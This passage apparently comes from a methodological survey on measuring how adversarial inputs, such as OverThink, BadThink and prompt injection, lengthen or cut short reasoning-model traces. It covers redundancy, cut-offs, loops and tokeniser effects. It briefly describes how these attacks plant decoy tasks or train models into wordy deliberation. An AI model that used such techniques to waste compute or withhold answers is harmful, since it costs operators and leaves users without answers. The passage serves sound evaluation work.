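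Token count correlated more strongly with the content of the traces. Longer traces had more claims checking the solution relative to claims leading to it (correlation 0.53), and a smaller share of their claims was correct (−0.576). The second correlation also held among puzzles of the same size, ranging from −0.324 to −0.771. A model can therefore make more mistakes in a long trace and still reach the right solution.

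Traces with more restatements per claim tended to be slightly more efficient (a correlation of 0.27), so restating a claim was not necessarily a waste. Repeating the key constraints may have kept the models on course, or the models may restate more when they are already close to a solution.

### How much of a trace is redundant?

Zhai and colleagues measure how much earlier a model could have stopped. They divide a trace with a correct answer into N steps, mainly at paragraph breaks and at words such as "So" or "Wait". They then cut the trace after the first step, force the model to answer immediately, and repeat this with two steps, three steps and so on. If k is the smallest number of steps after which the model answers correctly, then

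redundant share = 1 − k / N

A trace of 20 steps that already leads to the correct answer after step 4 has a redundant share of 80%.

They tested four models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem. The table gives the results for GSM8K first and MATH-500 second. In the last column, GPT-4o-mini, which produces no reasoning trace, reads the shortened trace and answers in place of the tested model.

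| Model | Average steps | Median steps needed | Redundant share | Redundant share, GPT-4o-mini answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.0, 21.3 | 1, 2 | 77.8%, 69.0% | 58.1%, 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.0, 46.1 | 1, 1 | 92.5%, 91.0% | 59.7%, 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 5.5, 32.4 | 1, 5 | 67.5%, 61.3% | 34.1%, 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 16.4, 61.6 | 1, 1 | 90.6%, 90.9% | 33.5%, 31.0% |

The redundant share was lower on harder problems. Between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH-500, it fell from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73.1% to 46.1% for R1-Distill-7B. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking still had shares above 80% at the hardest level.

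These results suggest that the clean trace in a length ratio already contains a lot of unnecessary text, so a ratio of 2 may compare two wasteful traces. Zhai and colleagues attribute the waste to training that rewards a correct answer but does not penalise length. In their mathematical model, another attempt at progress can only raise the chance of success, so the best policy never has a finite average length. Their model does not allow for further reasoning to spoil a correct solution, as it may in practice.

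There are also reasons to be cautious about the very high shares. In six of the eight tests, the median trace needed only its first step, which may do little more than restate the question. The model may have been able to answer without any trace, because the problem was easy or had appeared in its training data. Since the definition starts at k = 1, it can't distinguish this case from one in which the first step contained the essential reasoning. The forced answer could also be a lucky guess that the model replaces with a wrong answer as it continues.

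A step that doesn't change the answer can still be useful. A model's first answer may be wrong, so checking it has some value even when the check finds no mistake. Here, "redundant" means only that the model would have given the correct answer without the later steps.

The redundant share also depends on where the extra text appears. If an attack adds useless text after the model has solved the problem, the share rises. If the useless text comes before the solution, and the model can't answer without working the problem out, k rises along with N and the method counts the padding as necessary. The share could then fall. For example, a trace with four useful steps followed by 16 redundant ones has a redundant share of 80%. Adding 20 useless steps at the start raises k to 24 and N to 40, which lowers the share to 40%.

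### Length as a sign of difficulty

There is also evidence that trace length measures something meaningful. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people read short descriptions of how an event began and ended, then chose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. Seven reasoning models answered the same 160 questions. Arthur then tested whether the questions that took people longer also led to longer traces.

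All seven models tended to produce longer traces on questions that took people longer to answer. Longer questions take more time to read, so Arthur controlled for prompt length. With that control, the correlation between human response time and reasoning tokens ranged from 0.229 for Qwen3-32B to 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B. Response times therefore accounted for about 5% to 30% of the variation in trace length that prompt length did not explain. Averaging 25 runs at a higher temperature raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55, as expected if chance variation had partly hidden the relationship.

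The link also appears in DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Its correlation was 0.197 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's was higher, at 0.327, but the difference was not statistically significant.

On this evidence, a longer trace often means that the problem was harder for the model, which is different from bad reasoning. Difficulty therefore confounds the correlations between length and accuracy. The link between length and difficulty seems to weaken when problems are beyond a model's abilities. In Su and colleagues' study, DeepScaler averaged 5,846 tokens on MATH problems that both models failed in all ten attempts, but 6,646 on problems that the other model always failed and DeepScaler solved at least once.

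With an adversarial input, the length of the trace may be unrelated to the difficulty of the question. In the example at the start of the section, the list of primes makes the trace longer without making the question about pens harder. Evidence from ordinary questions can't show how much of an attack's effect comes from added difficulty and how much from added tasks.

### Counting only the correct answers

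Researchers sometimes report length only for responses with correct answers, to show that an attack increases compute without changing the answer. This can seriously distort the length ratio, because the attack may change which problems the model gets right.

Suppose a model solves ten problems on clean inputs, five easy and five hard. An attack doubles every trace and causes four of the hard problems to fail:

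| Problems | Clean tokens per problem | Adversarial tokens per problem | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 easy | 500 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 5 hard | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1 |

The clean average is 2,250 tokens. The adversarial average for all ten problems is 4,500, a ratio of 2.0. But the six correct responses under attack average 2,167 tokens, a ratio of 0.96. Counting only correct responses makes an attack that doubled every trace appear to have shortened them slightly, because most of the long traces are excluded from the average.

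Comparing only the problems the model solves in both conditions gives the right ratio in this example. Those six problems average 1,083 tokens on clean inputs and 2,167 under attack, so the ratio is again 2.0. But this comparison can also miss part of the effect. If the traces for the four failed problems had grown to 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the ratio of means for all ten problems would be 3.4, while the ratio for the six solved problems would remain 2.0. The safest approach is to report lengths for all responses, and separately for correct and incorrect ones.

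The same selection affects studies of trace content. Zhai and colleagues could calculate redundancy for only 1,880 of their 2,520 traces because the other quarter had wrong answers. Their results therefore leave out the traces in which reasoning failed, which are especially relevant when an attack is meant to cause errors.

### Ways to assess the content

Researchers who can read the trace can check what the extra tokens contain in several ways. The table shows these methods applied to the four invented traces.

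| Method | Result on the invented traces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count repeated phrases | Picks out the repetition | Misses repetition in different words |
| Count hesitation words such as "wait" or "perhaps" | Picks out the hesitation between prices | Depends on the model's writing style |
| Label each step and its links | Could separate all four | Labels contain errors and need rules for each task |
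| Ask another model to judge the trace | Could separate all four | Results depend on the judge |
| Find where the answer first appears | Leaves 57% to 70% of the text after the answer in all four | Does not distinguish checking from waste |

Counting words is easy to do and repeat. It would detect traces like those of BadThink's loop baseline, but not padding with constantly varied wording. Srivastava and colleagues counted expressions such as "wait" and "let me double-check", and the count fell from 21 to 1 when they used batches. A drop like this could mean that the trace no longer contained needless hesitation, or that the model no longer checked its work.

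Labelling steps gives more detail but adds another source of error. When Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 of their automatically labelled inferences by hand, 151 were fully correct, and most of the errors were missing premises. The efficiency score varied by only 1.9% across six labelling models, though all six could share the same mistakes. The method works best on tasks such as puzzles, where a program can check the claims. Traces about legal questions or news articles usually can't be checked this way.

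A judge model can read any kind of trace, but the redundancy table shows that the choice of model can change the result a lot. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, the redundant share was 90.9% when the model completed its own shortened traces and 31.0% when GPT-4o-mini completed them. Neither figure is simply correct, because Qwen3 may be better at solving the problem from a short prefix, while GPT-4o-mini may need steps that Qwen3 doesn't. A study that uses a judge should compare the judge's labels with human ones on a sample of both clean and adversarial traces, since the judge could be reliable on one kind and not the other.

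Finding where the answer first appears is simpler, but a model may output a number as a guess long before its reasoning supports it. Forcing an answer after each step avoids searching the text for the number, but it requires many extra runs and still has the problems with guesses and early padding described above.

None of these methods works when the provider hides the trace. Berdoz and colleagues left GPT-5 out of their structural analysis for this reason, although it solved more puzzles than any of the three open models and used the fewest tokens. An outside researcher may know how many reasoning tokens a hidden trace contains, but not whether they include a useful check or a list of primes. Running the same inputs on an open model can suggest what happened, but the two models may respond to an attack differently.

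Even a visible trace may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Arthur cites research in which models performed better on some tasks after generating meaningless filler tokens. So text that looks useless to a reader or a judge model may still give the reasoning model time for calculations that don't appear in the text.

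## What happens to the ratio when reasoning stops early or hits the limit?

A length ratio is easiest to interpret when the model finishes both traces and gives an answer each time. An adversarial input can prevent this in two ways. The model may stop reasoning much sooner than on the clean input, which usually gives a ratio below 1, or it may still be reasoning when it reaches the token limit, so the length of the full trace is unknown.

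### Ratios below 1

Suppose the clean trace takes 2,000 tokens and the adversarial trace 200, a ratio of 0.1. Several things could have happened:

- The model found a shorter route to the correct answer.
- It guessed, and the guess was wrong.
- It refused to answer, perhaps because it recognised the input as an attack.
- It stopped without giving any answer.

A measure designed to detect lengthening counts attacks that shorten reasoning as failures. BadThink's attack success rate, for example, counts only traces that more than double in length. The two OverThink variants that shortened o1's reasoning failed by the attackers' own standard, even though o1's accuracy fell.

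Researchers need more than the length ratio to tell these outcomes apart. They can check the response against a reference answer to separate the efficient solution from the wrong guess, and count answer tokens to detect a missing answer. To identify a refusal, a person or a grader model has to read the response.

### DeepSeek-R1's empty answers

*Process or Result?* (March 2025) reports the best-known case of early termination under attack, which was discovered by accident. On certain inputs, DeepSeek-R1 stopped reasoning and the API returned an empty answer. The traces still contained a fairly complete solution, so they were not necessarily short. If a model stops just before it would have answered, the length ratio can be close to 1 even though the user receives no answer.

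Cui, Cai and Wang (2025) studied the fault a month later in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*. They found it both on DeepSeek's own service and on Volcano Engine, another company's cloud platform, so it was not specific to one provider's set-up. In one group of 25 inputs, each tried three times, about 65% of attempts produced no answer. They counted empty answers directly instead of using length.

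Both papers are about the original DeepSeek-R1. There seems to be no published retest on later DeepSeek models or current deployments, so it is unclear whether the fault still exists.

Models also stop early without an attack. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 could become overwhelmed and produce nonsensical text when the input or its own reasoning grew too long. Cui and colleagues report that it also stopped before finishing its reasoning in such cases. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) sorted failed traces from tasks where a model must track a changing state exactly, such as the order of shuffled items. They attributed 21% of the failures to stopping too early and 11% to circular reasoning. Most of the others were mistakes in tracking the state or applying the rules, which may not affect length.

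Fine-tuning can cause early termination too. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) counts incomplete traces and separates those that reached the limit from those the model ended early. In one fine-tuned model, 55.1% of the traces were incomplete but only 0.4% had reached the limit. In another case, 41.8% were incomplete and 39.8% had reached it. A higher limit could help only in the second case.

### When shortening and lengthening cancel out

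If an attack shortens some traces and lengthens others, the average can hide both effects. Take ten problems with clean traces of 2,000 tokens each. Under attack, five traces grow to 3,800 tokens and five shrink to 200. The total is 20,000 tokens in both conditions:

(5 × 3,800 + 5 × 200) / (10 × 2,000) = 1.0

The ratio of means is 1.0, as if nothing had happened, although every trace changed drastically. The mean of ratios, the median ratio and the ratio of medians are also 1.0. The exceedance rate for a threshold of 2 is zero because the traces that lengthened grew by a factor of only 1.9. The geometric mean does change, to 0.44, but this makes it look as though the attack generally shortened the reasoning.

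The simplest remedy is to publish the distribution of the ratios, or at least the share below 0.5 as well as the share above 2. In the example, half of the ratios are below 0.5. For a single figure, one can average the absolute values of the log ratios, which treats a halving and a doubling as equally large changes:

exp[(|ln r₁| + … + |ln rₙ|) / n]

This gives 4.4 for the ten problems, so the typical trace grew or shrank by that factor. Random variation also raises this figure above 1, so it should be compared with a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompts.

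### Shorter reasoning can be better

A shorter trace does not always mean a worse answer. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. HiToM, the hardest of their three benchmarks, includes questions with up to four levels of nested belief, such as what one character thinks another believes. When a trace reached a chosen length, the researchers ended it and made the model answer.

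On HiToM, capping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 70.6%. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 55.8%, so the first 1,500 tokens were evidently useful. The benefit was much smaller on ToMATO, a benchmark of everyday conversations, where a cap of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 71.4% to 72.8%, slightly below the 73.2% it scored without reasoning. The 72.8% figure is the best result from several caps, so chance may have contributed to the gain.

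The token limit could also explain the large gain on HiToM. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting, and their accuracy scores don't separate wrong answers from missing ones. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, that is 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, which is close to the limit. Some of the long responses marked wrong may have been unfinished. If the same was true of Qwen3-8B, part of the cap's benefit came from making sure there was an answer to mark.

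Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) counted unfinished traces in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*. They gave seven open models programming tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens, then forced each model to answer after less reasoning. For CodeReason-7B, which often reached the limit, a moderate cap raised the share of correct programs by almost 20 percentage points. Larger Qwen models, which rarely reached it, gained little or nothing. On the harder tasks, several models kept improving as the cap rose. The right amount of reasoning therefore depends on the model and the task, so a ratio below 1 could mean that a model's reasoning got closer to the right length or further from it.

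### The highest ratio a study can measure

At the other end of the scale, the token limit places a ceiling on the length ratio:

highest measurable ratio = token limit / clean length

With a limit of 32,000 tokens and a clean trace of 8,000, the ratio can't exceed 4. An adversarial trace that would have run to 80,000 tokens gets a ratio of 4 instead of 10. The maximum ratio is lower for problems with longer clean traces, so the limit can reverse comparisons. The table gives two invented examples, one comparing problems and one comparing models.

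| | Clean tokens | Full adversarial length | Token limit | True ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1,000 | 6,000 | 32,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Hard problem | 8,000 | 80,000 | 32,000 | **10** | **4** |
| Model A | 2,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 | **20** | **8** |
| Model B | 2,000 | 24,000 | 32,000 | 12 | 12 |

The attack affects the hard problem more than the easy one, but the measured ratios suggest the opposite. Model A appears more robust than Model B only because its limit was lower.

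Clean traces can reach the limit too. If only the clean trace is cut off, the denominator is too small and the ratio too high. If both traces are cut off, the ratio is exactly 1 whatever the attack did. This is a realistic problem on difficult benchmarks. In the study by Twist and colleagues, which involved no attack, more than half of the responses reached the reasoning limit for several combinations of model and benchmark.

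A cut-off trace still accurately records how many tokens the model generated. In the example above, if the operator enforces a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model generates four times as many tokens under attack, not ten. But the limit distorts conclusions about how strong the attack is or how the model would behave without a limit.

### How often do traces reach the limit?

The share of responses that reach the token limit varies between studies. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) set a limit of 65,536 tokens and generated 45,000 responses to MATH-500 problems with three models, two of them reasoning models. Only 31 responses reached the limit. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding systems, set a limit of 128,000 tokens and recorded no cut-offs in 500 single-call runs for each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna. None of these runs involved an attack, so the figures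 don't show how often an attack designed to lengthen responses would reach such limits.

Even rare cut-offs can strongly affect some summaries. In Chen's data, Llama-3.3-70B, which has no separate reasoning trace, typically wrote 463 tokens, but six of its 15,000 responses reached the limit. These six added only about 26 tokens to the average length but made up 60.2% of the sum of squared lengths, a rough measure of compute that gives extra weight to long responses. In a study of 100 problems, a single 65,536-token response would add 655 tokens to the average.

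Some attack studies don't make clear how the limit affected their results. On ReasoningBomb's puzzles, MiniMax-M2's average trace length was 94% of the limit, which suggests that many traces were cut off, but the average doesn't show how many. In the BadThink tests, outlier screening may have removed some traces that reached the limit. It is also unclear how the limit affected the accuracy scores that Gong and colleagues reported.

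### Endless loops and slow progress

When two traces are cut off at the same length, one model may have been close to an answer while the other was repeating the same paragraph and would never have stopped.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, give an example of slow progress. They asked Qwen3-8B several times for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. One response found the answer after 1,478 tokens, and another gave a wrong answer after 3,032. A third was testing small primes one after another and had got to 43 when it hit the limit. With more tokens, it might well have reached 97.

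A loop may never end on its own. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) explains how this can happen. Before picking each token, the software often keeps only the most probable candidates, up to a combined probability of, say, 95%. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 95%, the software discards every alternative. When this is true at every position, the loop is locked and will continue until the token limit. A locked loop has no full length, so there is no true length ratio to estimate.

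Other loops have some chance of ending at each repetition. Suppose a loop is 50 tokens long and the limit leaves room for 600 repetitions. If the chance of ending is 1% per repetition, the probability that the loop is still running at the limit is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If the chance is 0.1%, the probability is about 55%. Within any practical limit, a loop with a very small chance of ending therefore looks much like one that never ends.

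Twist and colleagues recorded a loop if the end of a trace repeated itself exactly at least three times over at least 2,000 characters. They found loops in 94% of the traces that used up the limit, but in only 1% of those that went past 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer. Loops therefore separated endless traces from long ones quite well, although for the model OLMo3-7B, only 62% of the traces that used up the limit contained a detected loop.

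These results come from runs at temperature zero, where there is no random sampling to break a repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found looping in every reasoning model it tested at that setting, though larger models in each family looped less. Chen used a temperature of 0.6 and still found exact repetition at the end of 25 of the 31 cut-off responses.

Whether a trace counts as a loop also depends on the definition. *Wait, Wait, Wait...* requires the same sequence of 30 units to appear at least 20 times. A 700-character paragraph repeated three times at the end of a trace would be a loop under Twist and colleagues' definition but not under this one. Both definitions can miss a model that keeps returning to the same idea in new words.

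Another check is to continue the cut-off traces with a higher limit. Some of the slow ones will then finish, while locked loops will use up the additional tokens. This takes little extra compute if few traces were cut off.

### How to handle cut-off traces

Every study can report its token limit and the share of traces that reached it, separately for clean and adversarial inputs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this share the primary diagnostic for such problems and warns that a score with many cut-offs is not a clean estimate of a model's ability. The share is easy to collect because APIs commonly return the reason generation stopped. *GVS5H* counted its cut-offs this way.

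If the limit cuts off a large share of responses, the best remedy is to raise it until the results stop changing. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of responses, and accuracy levelled off only at about 512 tokens. Reasoning models need far higher limits, but the procedure is the same.

Medians help when a higher limit is too expensive. If fewer than half of the adversarial traces are cut off, the median length of the adversarial traces is the same as it would be without a limit, because every cut-off trace is in the upper half either way. This may not hold for the median of the ratios. If a problem has a long clean trace, its adversarial trace can reach the limit at a ratio of only 2, which may be below the median even though the ratio would be above it without the limit.

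Survival analysis offers a more general treatment. Medical researchers developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive, so that a patient's survival time is known only to exceed a certain number of months. A cut-off trace is similar, because its recorded length is a minimum. Suppose five problems have a limit of 32,000 tokens and all the clean runs finished:

| Problem | Clean tokens | Adversarial tokens | Length ratio |
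|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 12,000 | 1.5 |
| B | 16,000 | 32,000, cut off | at least 2 |
| C | 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 |
| D | 8,000 | 32,000, cut off | at least 4 |
| E | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 |

What share of the problems has a ratio above 3? Treating the cut-off lengths as complete gives 40% (D and E). Dropping the cut-off problems gives 33% (E alone among A, C and E). The standard method of survival analysis, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works upwards through the ratios:

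1. At 1.5, one of the five problems (A) finishes, so 80% of the problems have a ratio above 1.5.
2. At 2, B leaves the calculation, because its ratio could be anything above this.
3. At 3, one of the three remaining problems (C) finishes, so two-thirds of them continue. The estimated share above 3 is 80% × 2/3, or 53%.

The estimate assumes that B would have behaved like the problems that remained after it dropped out. This is doubtful because B has the longest clean trace, and problems with long clean traces often have lower ratios under attack. It is safer to say that the share is between 40% and 60%, depending on whether B's true ratio is above 3. The recorded totals are 100,000 and 38,000 tokens, so the true ratio of means is at least 2.6.

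Survival analysis can't recover what would have happened beyond the limit without further assumptions. If researchers apply it to lengths instead of ratios, and every trace has the same limit, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the observed share of traces still running at each length. Survival analysis also can't give a finite average length if some traces are locked loops.

Jiang and colleagues extend the approach by separating responses that finish with a correct answer from those that finish with an incorrect one. For any number of tokens, their model estimates the probabilities that a response has finished correctly, finished incorrectly or not yet finished. They fitted it to 1,400 competition problems, using ten responses per problem from each of ten model configurations, and tested its predictions on another 1,387 problems. Weaker models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while several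 stronger ones more often failed by running out of tokens.

An attack can do harm and still raise accuracy among finished responses. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 clean problems correctly and 20 incorrectly. Under attack, it answers 72 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and the other 20 responses reach the limit without an answer. Accuracy among finished responses rises from 80% to 90%, but the user receives eight fewer correct answers. However, a cut-off response may still contain a solution. *GVS5H* notes that many of its cut-off runs contained a complete program earlier in the text.

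## How does the tokeniser affect the count?

Two models can produce different token counts for the same text if they use different tokenisers. Even with a single tokeniser, 1,000 characters of English prose take far fewer tokens than 1,000 characters of emoji. A length ratio can therefore rise because an attack changed the kind of text in the trace, even if the amount of text stayed the same.

A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces, roughly 100,000 to 260,000 in recent tokenisers. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a large sample of text using byte-pair encoding. They start with the smallest units, find the pair that most often occurs side by side, add it to the vocabulary as a new piece, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The tokeniser then represents a common word as a single piece and a rare word as several.

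This explains most of the differences between kinds of text:

- English prose consists mostly of common words. A widespread rule of thumb is four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token.
- Digits can follow one another in almost any order, so few long sequences are common enough to enter the vocabulary. A long number breaks into short groups.
- Code repeats keywords and standard phrases, which makes for long pieces, but it also contains invented names and symbols.
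- Emoji and other rare characters may have no piece of their own, so a single character can take several tokens.
- Other languages depend on how much of the vocabulary covers them. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, compared seven tokenisers on 100 languages. On Hindi, the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3 fitted 5.5 times as much text into each token as that of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On English, the gain was less than 1.1 times.

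### How many characters fit in a token?

*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) measured characters per token for ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text. These included essays, technical papers, Python code, web pages, financial tables and the digits of π, with 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters for each kind.

| Comparison | Difference in characters per token |
|---|---|
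| Between tokenisers, on digits or emoji | About 100% from lowest to highest |
| Between tokenisers, on the other six kinds of text | About 20% to 50% |
| Within most tokenisers, emoji against essays or code | Nearly tenfold |
| Essays against technical papers | About 25% |

The models also differed on single words. For the 5,000 most common English words, Claude's and Gemini's tokenisers averaged well above the usual 0.75 words per token. DeepSeek's and Mistral's averaged closer to 0.6 over the 10,000 most common words. On words drawn at random from a dictionary, the averages fell to between 0.35 and 0.45. A list of 600 words would take 800 tokens at 0.75 words per token, 1,000 at 0.6 and 1,500 at 0.4.

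Tokenisers usually differ less on ordinary sentences than on rare words. The tokeniser of early Llama models splits "Antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's splits it into five. A simple twelve-word sentence took between 15 and 18 tokens across the tokenisers of several Llama, Mistral and GPT models. Recent tokenisers may be converging on code. Gubler found that those of Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS were almost equally efficient on programming languages, although they differed a good deal on natural languages.

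Neither study used reasoning traces. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* comes closer, with 2025 models' responses to short factual questions, maths problems and logic puzzles. Open models produced about 3 to 3.4 characters per token, counting the trace and the answer together. The usual estimate of four would therefore undercount the tokens in such responses by 15% to 25%. In the theory-of-mind study by Gong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which would be about 2,400 to 3,300 tokens at the measured rate. The usual estimate gives 2,000 to 2,500, which is closer to the study's limit of 2,048 tokens. The measured rate therefore makes the limit a less likely explanation for those errors.

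### When the effect cancels

Let k be the average number of characters per token, with one value for the clean trace and one for the adversarial trace. Then

token ratio = character ratio × (k for the clean trace / k for the adversarial trace)

If both traces contain the same kind of text, the two values of k are equal and the tokeniser has no effect on the ratio. If the attack changes the kind of text, they differ. Suppose the clean trace is prose and the adversarial trace is mostly digits:

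| | Characters | Characters per token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trace, prose | 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial trace, digits | 8,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Ratio | 2 | | 4 |

The model wrote twice as much text but generated four times as many tokens. The token ratio of 4 is the better measure of resource use, because the model made four times as many forward passes. But it is too high by a factor of 2 as a measure of how much more text the model wrote.

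Most attacks would change only part of the trace. If the model wrote its original 4,000 characters of prose and then 4,000 characters of digits, it would generate 3,000 tokens, for a ratio of 3.

Removing a number from a word problem probably has little effect on k, because the model keeps rereading the same kind of question. OverThink could have a larger effect if a factual question normally produces prose and the planted task produces calculations. The 25% gap between essays and technical papers suggests its rough size. If the clean trace resembled an essay and the adversarial one a technical paper, OverThink's 18× increase in tokens on o1 would be about 14× in characters. BadThink could have the opposite effect, because its training examples put wordy deliberation before mathematical reasoning. A tenfold increase in tokens might then be up to 12.5-fold in characters.

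A factor of 1.25 matters little for a ratio of 18, but it could account for all of a ratio of 1.25. Small ratios therefore need more care, as they do with chance variation.

### Comparing models

Absolute token counts depend on the tokeniser. Suppose two models write identical traces, with 12,000 characters on the clean input and 36,000 on the adversarial one. If the first model's tokeniser averages four characters per token, its count rises from 3,000 to 9,000. If the second model's tokeniser averages three, its count rises from 4,000 to 12,000. The attack appears to add 6,000 tokens to one and 8,000 to the other, although the extra text is the same. The length ratio is 3 for both models, so it is the fairer comparison here.

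This gives a rough test of whether tokenisers could explain a gap between models. Under OverThink on SQuAD, o1 averaged 7,440 reasoning tokens and Gemini 2.5 averaged 6,120, a 22% gap that the tokenisers alone could produce. In the test of contradictory documents by Zhang and colleagues, the attack added seven times as many tokens on Qwen-Plus as on DeepSeek-R1, a gap far too large for tokenisers to explain.

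Ratios lose their advantage if the attack changes the kind of text and the two tokenisers treat the new kind differently. Suppose two tokenisers both average four characters per token on prose, but on digits the first averages three and the second 1.5. A clean trace of 4,000 characters of prose takes 1,000 tokens with either. An adversarial trace of 6,000 digits takes 2,000 tokens with the first and 4,000 with the second, so the length ratio is 2 with the first and 4 with the second.

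### A new tokeniser in a new version

The tokeniser can also change between two versions of one model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the new tokeniser would split the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6's did, depending on the content. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted 7,335 tokens in the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's message) with the new tokeniser and 5,039 with the old one, a factor of 1.46. The count for a text-heavy 30-page PDF rose by a factor of only 1.08. According to a daily.dev summary of another developer's tests, counts rose by factors of 1.29 to 1.47 for English and code, but only 1.01 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean text.

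Suppose the old version has a clean trace of 1,000 tokens and an adversarial trace of 5,000, and the new version writes the same texts. If the new tokeniser raises both counts by a factor of 1.3, they become 1,300 and 6,500:

- The number of added tokens rises from 4,000 to 5,200.
- The length ratio stays at 5.
- Dividing the new adversarial count by the old clean count would give 6.5, so researchers can't reuse clean runs from the earlier version.

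If the adversarial trace were in Chinese and the clean one in English, a change of tokeniser that multiplied the Chinese token count by 1.01 and the English count by 1.3 would lower the length ratio from 5 to 3.9.

The new tokeniser affects cut-offs as well. If it produces 1.3 times as many tokens for the same text, a limit of 32,000 tokens holds only as much text as about 24,600 old tokens, so more traces will reach the limit.

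A new version rarely writes the same text as the old one. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 thinks more than its predecessor at higher effort levels, so a higher token count could reflect longer reasoning, smaller tokens or both. For visible text, researchers can separate the two effects by running saved responses through both tokenisers. They can do this with Anthropic's token-counting service, which accepts any Claude model and which Willison used for his comparison.

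### The output-to-input ratio

The tokeniser can affect the two counts in an output-to-input ratio independently, because a prompt and an output are often different kinds of text. A length ratio compares two outputs, which are often similar kinds of text.

Unusual prompts raise the ratio's denominator because they use more tokens for their length. Roberts and colleagues replaced random characters in an essay and found that the number of characters per token fell steeply as the damage increased. At four characters per token, a 400-character prompt has 100 tokens, so a 10,000-token response gives a ratio of 100. A garbled prompt of the same length at two characters per token would have 200 tokens, and the same response would give a ratio of 50. A response full of digits would raise the ratio by increasing the numerator.

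A new tokeniser can also change the output-to-input ratio when the text stays the same. Willison measured token counts that grew by factors of 1.46 and 1.08. If the prompt grew by the first factor and the response by the second, the ratio would fall by 26%.

### Characters, bytes, words and steps

For visible traces, researchers can avoid the tokeniser by counting bytes, characters or words instead. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* that the byte count is a property of the text, whereas the token count depends on the tokeniser. Character and word counts are also properties of the text. But each unit has problems, especially when the language changes. The table uses the English word "thinking" and a Chinese equivalent, 思考.

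| Unit | English | Chinese | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 8 | 2 | Carry different amounts of information in different scripts |
| Bytes in UTF-8, the usual text encoding | 8 | 6 | Depend on how the encoding stores each script |
| Words | 1 | 1 | Need rules for languages without spaces, and for equations and code |
| Reasoning steps | – | – | Depend on how the researcher defines a step |

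If an attack made a model switch from English to Chinese, the character count could fall sharply even though the reasoning was the same. Counting bytes would reduce this drop, because an English letter takes one byte in UTF-8 and a Chinese character takes three or four. But it can inflate the count for Cyrillic, Arabic or Hindi text, whose characters take two or three bytes each. Hindi text, for example, can take three times as many bytes as English text with the same number of characters.

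A study should also state what it counted as a character, although the choice hardly matters for English prose. Roberts and colleagues counted Unicode code points, the numbered units of the international standard for text. A flag emoji looks like one character but consists of two code points and takes eight bytes.

Words are easy to count in English but harder to count in languages like Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and Thai, which uses spaces between phrases. Gubler therefore counted words in some languages and characters or syllables in others, and warns against comparing the results across languages. Spacing also affects the count for equations. A program that splits text at spaces would count "3x+2=11" as one word and "3x + 2 = 11" as five.

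Reasoning steps are closer to what researchers often want to measure, but their count depends on the rule used to divide the text. The rule that Zhai and colleagues used can start a new step at "Wait", so an attack that made the model write "Wait" more often would increase the count even if each step contained less. A rule that splits only at paragraph breaks could miss the same change.

Dividing by bytes doesn't remove the tokeniser's influence from every measure. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied bits per byte, a common score for how well a model predicts text, which many researchers describe as independent of the tokeniser. They calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability, and it still favoured some vocabulary sizes. A byte-based length ratio avoids this problem because it uses the finished text rather than probabilities.

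If the trace is visible, the simplest approach is to calculate the length ratio in both tokens and characters. Dividing the token ratio by the character ratio shows how much the characters per token changed. In the example with digits, 4 / 2 = 2, so each token of the adversarial trace held half as much text.

### A study that counted both ways

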